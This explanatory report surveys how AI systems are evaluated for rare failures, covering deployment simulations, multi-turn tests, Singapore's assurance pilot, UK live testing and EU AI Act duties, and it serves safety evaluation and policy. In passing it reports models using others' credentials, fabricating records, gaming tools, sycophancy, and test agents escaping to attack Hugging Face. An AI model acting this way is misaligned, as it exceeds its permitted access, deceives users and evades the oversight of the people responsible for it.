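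Simulations are likely to miss very rare harms. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where trouble is likely and correcting for the bias. OpenAI also uses AI agents as auditors, which change the task and try again until they provoke a failure. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones. Like red-teaming, these audits do not produce a failure rate.

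Finally, old conversations cannot contain uses that did not yet exist. If a new model is the first that can manage a bank account, nobody will have used the previous one to do so. People's habits also change without new features. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. The researchers think more recent conversations would have given better forecasts. That would help with gradual changes in use, but not with features released alongside the new model.

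### Anthropic's tests of developing conversations

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, addresses the problem of testing a model on a single reply and gives recommendations based on the company's own testing. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company warns that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that answers the first message well may give a bad answer by the fifth.

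In one of the examples, described by Business Standard, a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may seem harmless, but together they reveal a plan to target vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends having a second language model play the user and react to each answer, so that the conversation can differ each time. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

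This standard is much stricter than grading one reply. If a model had an independent 2% chance of failing at each turn, it would fail at least once in about 10% of five-turn conversations (1 − 0.98^5) and 33% of twenty-turn ones. In practice the turns are not independent, because a user whose attempts are starting to work will keep trying.

Anthropic also objects to using refusals as the measure of safety. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on such a test but fail a person who needed support. It therefore wants developers to measure unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers, to have subject experts help decide what a good answer is, and to check automated graders against human ones.

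These tests cannot replace OpenAI's forecasts of how often a model will misbehave. In guidance on tests of users' wellbeing, Anthropic suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex tests with several turns. By the 3/n rule, 100 conversations without a failure would still be consistent with a rate of up to 3,000 failures per 100,000, many times higher than any rate in the table for GPT-5.4. The conversations are also deliberately difficult, and a language model plays the user. In the British medical trial, simulated patients got much better results than real people, so simulated conversations are weak evidence of what real users would do.

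A developer could combine the methods by starting from a real conversation and letting a simulated user continue it. Preliminary experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest that this would do little to improve forecasts of average rates. That does not conflict with Anthropic's advice, because people who slowly steer a chatbot towards a scam are probably too small a share of its users to affect the average much. A developer therefore has to test for them separately.

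## Trials of AI applications in use in Singapore and the UK

OpenAI's forecasts covered average ChatGPT traffic, but a hospital or bank that builds an application on a language model needs to know how that application will perform with its own documents, staff and customers. Testing a system for one such use is called contextual evaluation. Two voluntary programmes have tried this with working applications: Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, and AI Live Testing, which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs for financial firms.

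### How deployers in Singapore chose their risks

The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the pilot in February 2025. The pilot brought together 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications and 16 firms that specialise in testing them. No organisation could test an application it had built or deployed. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, seven of them in beta or with a limited group of users, so most of the pilot was not strictly pre-release testing. Twelve applications served the organisation's own staff, and twelve kept a human in the loop.

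Each deployer listed the risks it considered most important, and the testers covered some of them. At least 15 deployers listed inaccurate or incomplete answers as a risk. Other concerns were specific to the application. Checkmate, which runs a service for checking suspicious messages, feared that attackers would trick the service into labelling a scam as authentic. Fourtitude, which supplies a customer service chatbot in Malaysia, was concerned that the chatbot might offend religious and racial sensitivities.

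Some deployers began with a comprehensive list of AI risks and rated how much each one mattered for their application, as the bank Standard Chartered did with the accountancy firm PwC. Changi Airport and its testers started from what mattered to the airport and its passengers, without first consulting a regulatory framework. According to the Foundation, the airport's approach is often faster, but the deployer may have to justify its choices later. A comprehensive list gives more reassurance to a company that has to satisfy a regulator.

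### Why testers seldom used benchmarks

Testers used standard benchmarks for only five of the 17 applications. A public benchmark can show whether a chatbot produces toxic text, but it contains no questions about a bank's internal manual. Testers more often simulated unusual situations (ten applications), prepared test data specific to the application (nine) or red-teamed the system (seven).

Thirteen of the 17 groups had trouble finding or generating suitable test data. Privacy rules restricted access to real records, and the available records often lacked the labels needed for automatic scoring. Most testers ended up with a few hundred cases, although two used tens or hundreds of thousands.

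Testers used LLM judges to grade 13 or 14 of the applications and human reviewers to grade about as many, partly to check the LLM judges. They used fixed rules for nine or ten, mostly those that extracted data from documents.

Ready-made metrics also caused problems. Many testing tools measure "faithfulness", which can mean either that the source supports an answer or only that the source does not contradict it. If a shop's refund policy gives no deadline and its chatbot tells a customer that the deadline is 30 days, the answer fails under the first definition but passes under the second. Someone who knows the business has to decide which definition the application needs.

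Subject experts also narrowed down the risks, labelled test data, checked the automated graders and interpreted the results. The Foundation found that organisations agree in theory that they should involve experts early, but underestimate how much of the experts' time this will take.

### Colonoscopy reports at Changi General Hospital

AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes one application in detail. Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, had used a version of Anthropic's Claude to build a tool that reads a patient's colonoscopy report and the laboratory's report on the tissue. The tool extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of the polyps, and follows American guidelines to recommend when the patient should return. The hospital wanted eventually to use the tool without a person checking every summary.

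The hospital was worried about wrong facts and recommendations that departed from the guidelines. It also doubted its existing test, an off-the-shelf score for summary quality. Such a score may give every statement equal weight, even though a wrong polyp count can make the whole summary useless.

SoftServe, a consulting company, therefore tested the stages separately:

1. Doctors and hospital staff recorded the correct facts and recommendation for about 100 anonymised past reports.
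2. A program compared the eight facts that the tool had extracted with the correct ones.
3. It compared the tool's recommendation with the correct one.
4. It looked for contradictions, such as a size for the largest adenoma (a type of polyp) in a report with no adenomas.
5. SoftServe wrote the guidelines as a set of fixed rules in code and checked whether the tool's recommendation followed from the facts it had extracted.

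The scores are confidential, but the Foundation describes some of the findings. The tool sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong, which a test of the recommendation alone would have counted as a success. Different facts can lead to the same recommendation. Suppose that either one large polyp or many small ones is enough to bring a patient back early. If the tool miscounts the polyps of a patient who has a large one, its advice will still be right, but the same mistake could delay the return of a patient with only small ones by years.

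Extracting one fact at a time appeared to be significantly more accurate than asking for all eight at once. The tests also had faults. SoftServe's rules did not cover some unusual cases, and a planned check of whether the experts' answers were consistent with the guidelines did not happen during the pilot. If an expert had made a mistake, the program would have marked a correct answer wrong.

The work took about 30 hours. The Foundation concluded that 100 reports were too few to represent the variety of real ones. It suggested having the tool give each fact a confidence score, so that a person could check the doubtful cases, and quote the passage each fact came from. These changes would make human checking quicker, but the case study does not show that the hospital could safely do without it.

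Another tester, Resaro, altered 100 ordinary queries to Tookitaki's anti-money-laundering assistant by removing values and introducing numerical and logical errors. The metrics included whether the assistant's reports contained the right names, dates and amounts. These results are not public either. The Foundation chose not to ask any of the 17 pairs for test results, which probably made companies more willing to take part. As a result, the pilot shows how the organisations tested their applications, but not how well the applications performed or whether the tests predicted later failures.

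### What the Starter Kit recommends

The OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes how the pilot has continued since July 2025, again matching companies with testers. IMDA also used lessons from the pilot in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines published in January 2026 after consultation with more than 60 companies. The kit covers inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to malicious prompts.

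The colonoscopy tool shows why IMDA recommends testing the whole application first and then its components, even if the final outputs look good. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. By the 3/n rule, even 200 prompts without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5%.

The guidelines also repeat a mistake from a guest article in the pilot report. Both state that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts, but it takes about 92,000. With 10,000 independent prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

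IMDA leaves each organisation to choose its own acceptance threshold rather than setting a universal one. It tells organisations to choose before testing, so that nobody can adjust the threshold to fit the results. An organisation may revise the threshold afterwards if it can justify the change, for instance because it has added a safeguard later in the process. Where no figure is obvious, the organisation can require the application to do at least as well as the people who do the work now, competing products, the underlying model or the previous version.

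For severe or irreversible harms, such as illegal content or dangerous answers about self-harm, IMDA recommends a "hard gate", which allows no failures on the benchmark. IMDA acknowledges that an application may still fail in unusual cases after passing.

Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, combines the two approaches. It has 1,600 prompts designed to provoke unsafe or embarrassing answers, and by default an application passes if 95% of its answers are safe. If an agency used every prompt, its chatbot could give 80 unsafe answers and still pass. But a single failure of the most serious kind, such as harmful specialist advice, requires investigation whatever the total score. The 95% threshold is based on the assumption that most users are not trying to break the system, so it would be a poor fit for an application that attracts determined attackers.

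### Testing with real customers in the UK

The FCA's programme goes further and observes AI systems while they serve real customers. The FCA's *Proposal for AI Live Testing* (2025) cited a survey in which 75% of 118 financial firms were using AI, mostly for internal work rather than to benefit customers directly. Firms had told the FCA that they wanted a safe place to test and deploy AI. In *AI Live Testing*, Towers (2026), who heads the FCA's data science unit, calls the problem "POC paralysis", in which a firm builds a proof of concept that works but never puts it into use. Towers argues that the risks and benefits of AI can only be understood in a specific use. The FCA therefore examines the whole system, including the people who oversee it and the controls on its inputs and outputs.

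The FCA also has a duty to support economic growth, and it offers firms regulatory support as well as scrutiny. Taking part does not certify a system or amount to an audit.

The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, from January 2026, set out three phases. In discovery, the firm and the FCA discuss what the system is for, how it works, who is responsible for it and what could go wrong. In framework validation, they examine whether the firm's tests, safeguards and monitoring address those risks. In the third phase, the firm runs the system with customers and monitors it against the agreed risks and metrics, and both sides evaluate the findings. Advai, an AI testing company that also tested Checkmate's service in the Singapore pilot, provides technical support.

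The first group began in October 2025 and included NatWest, Monzo, Santander and Scottish Widows. A second group of eight, including Barclays, Experian, UBS and Scottish Widows again, began in April 2026 (FCA, 2026). The second group's uses include investment support, explanations of credit scores, detection of money laundering, and agents that make payments.

Nobody outside the programme can yet judge how well it has worked. The FCA first promised an evaluation report for spring 2026, then for late 2026, and now for the first quarter of 2027. The measures of success suggested in the original proposal included the number of firms that tested successfully and evidence of good outcomes for consumers. They did not include a count of harmed customers, which would be more informative about the risks of live testing.

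### Safeguards for customers

Live testing exposes customers to mistakes that earlier tests did not catch. The FCA and each firm agree safeguards for that firm's system, including how to address any harm. The terms of reference set no general rule on whether customers must consent, how many may take part or what compensation they would get. Firms must still hold the permissions they need for regulated work, though the FCA may waive or modify some of its requirements where it thinks this appropriate. The FCA can also end a firm's participation at any time.

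The proposal gives a hypothetical example of a lender testing a new model for credit decisions. The lender could limit the number of loans it makes during the test, have people review the model's decisions, and set up a "stop button" procedure in case something goes wrong. It could also compare approval rates and interest rates across groups and regions.

The FCA has softened its wording on earlier testing. In April 2025 it wanted applicants to show "effective" testing before deployment, but in its 2026 terms it asks for "some". The standard may not be lower in practice, because the panel that selects firms also considers how mature the system is, and the framework validation phase comes before live testing. However, the new wording leaves more to the FCA's judgement.

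Limiting the number of customers in the test exposes fewer people to harm but makes rare harms harder to detect. The firm could expand the test in steps and run a check before each one, though some harms might still appear only after the full launch.

### Whether firms can validate a model at all

The FCA received 67 responses to its proposal, 52 of them from organisations it does not regulate, such as consultancies, technology companies and universities. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) reports that almost all respondents pointed out that an AI system may give different answers to the same input. They disagreed about whether firms can adequately validate such systems.

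A few respondents saw a conflict between using more capable models and being able to evaluate them. Respondents also warned that a model may behave very differently in use than in validation, even where the tests covered that behaviour. Others thought consistently good results in live use might give enough assurance, even if nobody could explain step by step how the model reached its decisions. The summary does not give the number on each side. Some respondents sell AI testing or governance services.

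Live testing reveals more when a firm can soon see that a decision was wrong. If a chatbot gives a customer the wrong interest rate, someone can check the answer the same day. Credit decisions are harder to check because a borrower may default long after the six months that each group's testing is expected to last, and a lender never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Live testing can measure refusal rates and complaints, but it cannot measure most wrongful refusals directly. The lender would need other evidence for that, such as expert review of a sample or a small experiment in which it lends to some people the model would refuse.

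Respondents also raised the cost of validating every model, the tendency of systems to get worse as data changes, and suppliers that update models without telling the firms that use them. Any of these could make an old test result unreliable.

### Is 95% accuracy enough?

Respondents asked, as an example of the decision firms face, whether a model that is right 90% of the time is good enough or whether it should reach 95%. They also asked whether matching a human is enough. To answer, a firm has to know how precisely its test measured accuracy and how much harm the remaining errors would do.

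Suppose an application gets 380 of 400 representative test cases right, a score of 95%. The 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 92% to 97%. This result is good evidence that the accuracy is above 90%, but does not show that the accuracy reaches 95%. For the whole interval to lie above 95%, the application would need to get at least 389 cases right. With 100 cases, roughly the number in the colonoscopy test, 95 correct would give an interval of about 89% to 98%, which contains both of the respondents' figures.

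A firm could use 380 as the pass mark. An application with a true accuracy of exactly 95% would fail about 44% of the time by chance, and one with an accuracy of 93% would pass about 7% of the time. More test cases would reduce both kinds of mistake.

Even if the firm knew the application was exactly 95% accurate, it would still have to decide whether that was acceptable. It would make 500 errors in 10,000 cases. If the application drafts emails that an adviser reads before sending, most of those errors may take only a few minutes each to fix. But if it makes credit decisions and the errors are wrongful refusals, 500 people may not get a loan they should have had.

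A simple calculation shows how the circumstances move the threshold. Let e be the application's error rate, c the share of its errors that a human checker catches, and L the average cost of an error that gets through. Let h be the share of cases that the existing process gets wrong, and S the saving per case from using the application. The application is no worse than the existing process if

e(1 − c)L ≤ hL + S, or e ≤ (h + S/L)/(1 − c).

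The saving S should be net of the checker's cost. The table applies this to invented examples in which the application saves £1 per case.

| Use | Existing error rate | Cost of an error that gets through | Share of errors caught | Lowest acceptable accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft emails, checked by staff | 3% | £50 | 50% | 90% |
| Credit refusals, hard to reverse | 3% | £1,000 | 0% | 96.9% |
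| Credit refusals with a quick appeal | 3% | £100 | 0% | 96% |
| Credit refusals, hard to reverse, checked by staff | 3% | £1,000 | 50% | 93.8% |
| Credit refusals, hard to reverse, with a worse existing process | 8% | £1,000 | 0% | 91.9% |

An accuracy of 95% is enough for the emails but not for unchecked credit refusals, unless the existing process is much worse. A quick appeal lowers the required accuracy only slightly here, because the saving is small compared with the harm. Human checking lowers it more, but only if the checkers catch half the errors. IMDA warns that people who review large volumes of output get tired and come to trust the machine. A firm can measure the share of errors its checkers catch (c) by adding known errors to the output they review.

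A firm also needs to measure the human error rate on the same cases, with the same grading. Otherwise it may compare the application's errors on easy test cases with its staff's errors on hard real ones. Even with a fair comparison, matching human performance may be a low standard. In the first Nairobi study, reviewers found treatment errors in over half of the unassisted visits, and few patients would accept that rate from a machine. One firm told the FCA, however, that people tend to expect an AI system to be perfect or nearly so, even when it already does better than a human reasonably could.

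The formula also has a moral weakness, because it lets the firm's savings offset its customers' losses. A regulator could reasonably set S to zero, so that the application must leave no more uncorrected harm than the existing process. The regulator could also apply the test to each group of customers separately, since an average error rate of 3% might combine 1% for most applicants with 15% for a minority. For catastrophic harms, a strict pass/fail requirement is more sensible than an average cost that nobody can estimate.

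Accuracy may also be the wrong measure. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, a system that flags no payments is 99% accurate but catches no fraud. The firm would need one threshold for the share of frauds the system catches and another for the share of honest payments it blocks.

### Writing down the context

Most figures in such a calculation depend on facts about a particular use. In three approaches from 2026, organisations record those facts before they test.

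IMDA's method starts with the ways people will commonly use the application. The organisation then rates how severe a failure would be, considering who it might harm and whether other systems depend on the output. It also rates how likely a failure is. Failure is more likely if the application acts without human approval, accepts open-ended questions or performs complex tasks. Fine-tuning the underlying model also increases the likelihood, because it can weaken the model's safeguards.

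CREX, a startup whose product estimates hotels' carbon emissions from invoices and electricity bills, used this approach because it did not know where to begin. Its main risk was that a wrong figure would make a hotel's sustainability report unreliable. It also identified the risks that someone would manipulate the system into reporting zero emissions and that the system would reveal a client's data. A general list of AI risks includes inaccuracy and malicious prompts, but a tester would not know from it to check whether the system could be made to report zero emissions falsely.

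The FCA does not prescribe a form. Its discovery phase produces a shared account of the system's purpose, risks and controls, and framework validation then checks whether the planned tests match that account. Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance* describes a more standardised proposal, the AI Solutions Quality Index. The index assigns separate quality indicators to each use and rates the system on a five-level scale instead of passing or failing it. A hospital could see from these ratings that a tool is excellent at extracting facts but mediocre at explaining its advice. Someone would still have to decide which levels are good enough for release.

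For the colonoscopy tool, a useful record would list the guidelines, the eight facts, the kinds of report the tool will read and the abbreviations they contain. It would also include what happens to a patient if each fact is wrong, which summaries a doctor will check, and the lowest acceptable accuracy for each fact. A tester could then see that neatly typed reports without abbreviations were the wrong test, and the hospital would know to test again if the guidelines changed.

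Such a record can contain only uses and harms that someone has thought of, so a firm that monitors only the risks it agreed with the FCA may miss a new one. An easy precaution would be to read a random sample of conversations or decisions without a list of expected faults.

### Cost and results that do not transfer

Many of the Singapore pairs spent 50 to 100 hours on a test over two to four weeks, though a few spent hundreds. A bank or a large hospital can spare that much time, but it is harder for a small company that has no specialists and releases a new version every month. Testing also takes more time if experts have to label new cases after each change to the prompt. Some of the work can be reused. The hospital's coded guidelines and labelled reports would remain useful if it replaced the model.

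The results transfer much less easily. A high score at Changi General Hospital would not show that the tool could read another hospital's reports, which might have a different layout and vocabulary. Different testers might also reach different conclusions about the same application, and participants in the pilot asked for standards that would prevent this. IMDA and Resaro tested a search assistant for Singapore Airlines and published the method in Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* as a reference for testers of similar tools. Another airline could reuse the procedure, but it would have to write its own questions and set its own threshold.

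## European law and thresholds for a model with no single purpose

The programmes in Singapore and the UK are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will make similar testing a legal duty for some systems. The Act places its heaviest demands on high-risk systems, including AI for recruitment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. It has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Most duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market. A company that uses the system in its own work is a deployer.

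### Tests for a stated purpose

The current text in the European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to test a high-risk system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are appropriate to the intended purpose". IMDA gives organisations in Singapore similar advice.

Article 9 contains no figures. Suppose the maker of a recruitment screener wants 95% confidence that the program wrongly rejects no more than 5% of qualified applicants. It could meet this threshold with 59 representative applications and no wrong rejections, because 0.95^59 ≈ 0.05. But if only six of the 59 came from an ethnic minority, the rate of wrong rejections for that group could still be as high as 39% (0.61^6 ≈ 0.05). The maker would need a separate threshold for each group and many more test cases. The article requires providers to consider children and other vulnerable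 groups, but lets them choose the metrics.

Testing is one part of a risk management process that continues throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them as far as is technically feasible. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who judges this, but in practice the provider does.

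The provider also needs a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Under the original version of the Act, the maker of a recruitment screener does this assessment itself. It can therefore choose the metrics, set the thresholds, run the tests and declare that the system has passed, though the authorities can inspect its documents. If a product already needs outside approval under EU safety law, the body that approves it generally checks the AI as well.

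The Act also allows tests in real conditions before release. For a recruitment screener, a national authority must approve the plan, and participants must give informed consent. The trial can last six months, with one extension, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These conditions protect applicants better than the FCA's terms, which set no general rule on consent. However, applicants who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse, so the results may not represent ordinary recruitment.

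The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on the system's performance after release. This duty, called post-market monitoring, is the Act's main protection against emergent behaviour in high-risk systems. Before release, the provider only has to look for risks that are known or reasonably foreseeable, and emergent behaviour is often neither. If monitoring reveals a new risk, the provider must include it in the risk management process.

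### One model in two products

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose from which to derive a threshold. Suppose a developer sells two companies access to the same language model. One builds a program that ranks job applicants, and the other a writing aid. The model tends to fill gaps in a text with plausible details. This may be useful in the first draft of a letter, which the writer will check, but the ranking program might credit an applicant with a degree they don't have. Any single limit on this tendency would be too strict for the writing aid or too loose for the ranking program.

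Once the high-risk rules apply, the main duties will be as follows.

| | Recruitment screener | Writing aid |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Describes the model's abilities and limits to the companies that build on it. If the model is among the most capable, tests it for large-scale risks | The same |
| Company that builds the product | Tests it against thresholds set in advance, assesses conformity and monitors it after release | No Article 9 tests, though some transparency rules may apply |
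| Employer that uses the product | Follows the instructions, assigns competent people to oversee it, monitors it and keeps logs | No comparable duties |

An employer could easily blur this division by pasting 200 applications into the writing aid and asking which candidates to interview. Under the Act, a company that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. The employer would then have to carry out all the tests in the table's second row, probably without knowing it. If the writing aid's maker had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, the maker would not have to give the employer its documentation.

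The employer also can't test much, because it sees the applications and the rankings but not the model's weights, most of its training data or the developer's full test results. It may not know that the developer has updated the model. The screener's maker sees more, because it wrote the prompts and receives the developer's documentation, but it has to trust much of what the developer tells it. If the maker fine-tunes the model, the developer's tests may no longer apply, as the insecure-code experiments showed.

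Rare faults are hard to notice from any one employer's records. Suppose 1,000 employers each use the screener on 500 qualified applicants a year, and a fault wrongly rejects one applicant in 10,000. About 95% of the employers will have no such case, although there will be about 50 in total. The screener's maker could find the pattern by pooling their data, as long as someone reviews a sample of the rejections. If the fault comes from the underlying model, it may also affect other companies' products, and only the model's developer can connect the cases.

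### What the Code of Practice requires

For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most advanced abilities. It presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part, along with a statement from the independent experts who led the drafting. They expected that part to apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

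Every developer that signs must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also consider whether the model creates other systemic risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights. Discrimination by one recruitment screener would probably not count as a systemic risk, because a much weaker model could discriminate just as badly.

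For each risk, the developer sets acceptance criteria, usually a series of measurable tiers of ability. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The developer may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, or add safeguards and assess the model again. Before release, the developer sends a report justifying its decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

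The criteria must include a safety margin to allow for later gains in ability, safeguards that people get around, and tests that underestimate the model. The developer must also consider how accurate similar past assessments have been. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, and OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 show how hard it would be to choose one. A twofold margin would have been ample for lying about tools but far too small for calculator hacking.

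The Code requires developers to supplement tests for known dangers with open-ended testing for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This could include the kind of question that exposed the insecure-code models, since the Code lists misalignment as a source of risk. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but it does not specify how much open-ended testing is enough, and an evaluator can hardly prove that a search for the unexpected was thorough.

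Qualified outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. If the developer starts looking for them early and finds none, it may proceed but must account for the added uncertainty. After release, the developer must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including its chain of thought and a version with as few safeguards as possible. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This access would help outsiders who want to replicate OpenAI's deployment simulation.

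A developer can skip these outside evaluations if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The new model's benchmark scores must be no higher, apart from minor differences, and there must be no known change in its tendencies that would materially increase the risk. This exemption saves work on minor updates, but a model with emergent behaviour could easily qualify for it, because benchmark scores may not reveal a change in tendencies, as happened with the models trained to sound warm.

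Developers also have to report serious incidents. The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harms. These periods start when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a developer that monitors poorly may miss incidents and never have to report them.

### Where the Code relies on experts

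Much of the Code depends on what experts consider "appropriate". They help choose which risks to assess, design the tests and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. A developer may express these estimates as numbers or as labels such as "moderate". It must also forecast when one of its models will exceed the highest tier it has reached so far, and it may use surveys and combined forecasts for this.

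The people who run the tests must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. As evidence of this expertise, the Code suggests a relevant doctorate, an established evaluation method or three years' experience. A person can have all three without ever having checked how often their judgements were right. The Code mentions reporting how closely human graders agree, but only as one example of how a developer might show that a test is sound.

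In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of experts, between 62% and 87% of respondents agreed that independent audits before release would be effective, depending on the type of risk. This is a reason to try such audits, but the survey collected opinions and did not measure how many dangerous models audits had caught.

### New dates and first enforcement

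The 2026 AI Omnibus, a law amending the Act, postponed the high-risk rules shortly before they were due to apply. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, delays in preparing technical standards and guidance were central to the decision.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
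| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, including recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Template for post-market monitoring plans | 2 February 2026 | 2 September 2027 |

General-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The monitoring template will have less legal force than planned. Under the earlier text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX*, the Commission was to adopt the template in a binding act, but it now only has to issue guidance. Makers of recruitment screeners may receive that guidance only three months before their duties begin. Systems already on the market may be exempt for longer. The Omnibus kept and clarified a grace period for them, according to *Digital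 Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Under the original Act, that period lasts until a system's design changes significantly. As of December 2026, no provider has had to run an Article 9 test, so there is no evidence of how well these tests work as a legal requirement.

The Commission can already evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It has few people to do this. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), while the Code's lead drafters had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit.

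The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had asked the largest companies how they used outside testers and monitored their models. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests, including those that attacked Hugging Face. She said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

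It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, since it generally exempts testing before a model reaches the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. Some legal experts disagree. In October, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted that the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, which covers incidents throughout a model's life, including development. Their voluntary commitments may therefore cover more than the law does.

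### The argument over testing before release

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that rules based on tests of the model alone can miss the sources of harm. A program that predicts loan defaults has a clear target, a limited range of inputs and known outcomes for comparison, so evaluators can reproduce one another's results. A general-purpose model has none of these. Its effects depend on prompts, further training, users and the organisation around it, and testing the model alone leaves most of these out. Wang and colleagues would rather regulate particular uses and their consequences. Their argument is conceptual, but the gap in performance between the models and their users in the British medical trial supports it.

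They also criticise using technical measures, such as the amount of computation in training, to decide which models to regulate. A small model can spread misinformation, while a large one may only do low-risk work such as climate modelling. Companies may also redesign a product to avoid a technical definition. When the EU regulated crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, which may be no safer.

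The main reply is that some harms are too severe to deal with afterwards. A court can order a company to compensate rejected job applicants, but no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic. Wang and colleagues accept this, and would allow rules on the technology itself if regulating its uses is impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the costs. Help with biological weapons arguably meets these conditions. Even then, they want regulators to consider every step leading to an attack, because controls on laboratories and biological materials may stop someone a model has helped.

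There are also few developers, and they know more about their models than anyone else. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that developers keep access to the core of the system and can control what they release. A developer that finds a fault can correct it for every product that uses its servers; otherwise, each employer would have to discover the fault separately. These are good reasons to make developers test and monitor their models, but they do not make developers good judges of recruitment.

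*Why we should regulate AI before development*, another article from the Centre for Future Generations, argues that even rules on release come too late, because someone may steal a dangerous model or an agent may keep learning after its tests. It proposes that governments define some systems as too risky to build and require safety guarantees before development starts. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, which shows that harm can come before release. But the proposal would require regulators to predict a model's abilities before it exists, which even developers cannot yet do reliably.

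Neither set of European rules would necessarily require a developer to test for a fault like GPT-4o's sycophancy. A general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, so Article 9 would not apply. Under the Code, OpenAI would have to consider public mental health when it listed possible systemic risks. It would also have to assess any major change in the model's tendencies before releasing an update. But if OpenAI decided that flattery was not a systemic risk, the Code would not require it to test for flattery either.

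## Psychiatrists who disagreed about safe answers

The European Code of Practice accepts a doctorate or three years' experience as evidence of expertise. In a 2026 study that Kiana Jafari led at Stanford, three psychiatrists with medical degrees and 4 to 13 years of clinical experience rated the same chatbot answers to people with mental health problems. Any two of them gave different scores about two-thirds of the time. Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* describes the work.

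The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users with conditions such as depression, psychosis and eating disorders. They varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages, for a total of 360 answers. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together practising with the rating scales and discussing their differences. Then each rated every answer alone, without knowing which model had written it.

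The psychiatrists scored eight factors from 1 to 5. Two were the potential severity and the likelihood of harm. The others were correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, practical encouragement, and boundaries, meaning whether the chatbot made its limits clear and recommended professional help. Three people rated each of the 360 answers, producing 1,080 annotations, or 8,640 separate scores.

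### How to measure agreement

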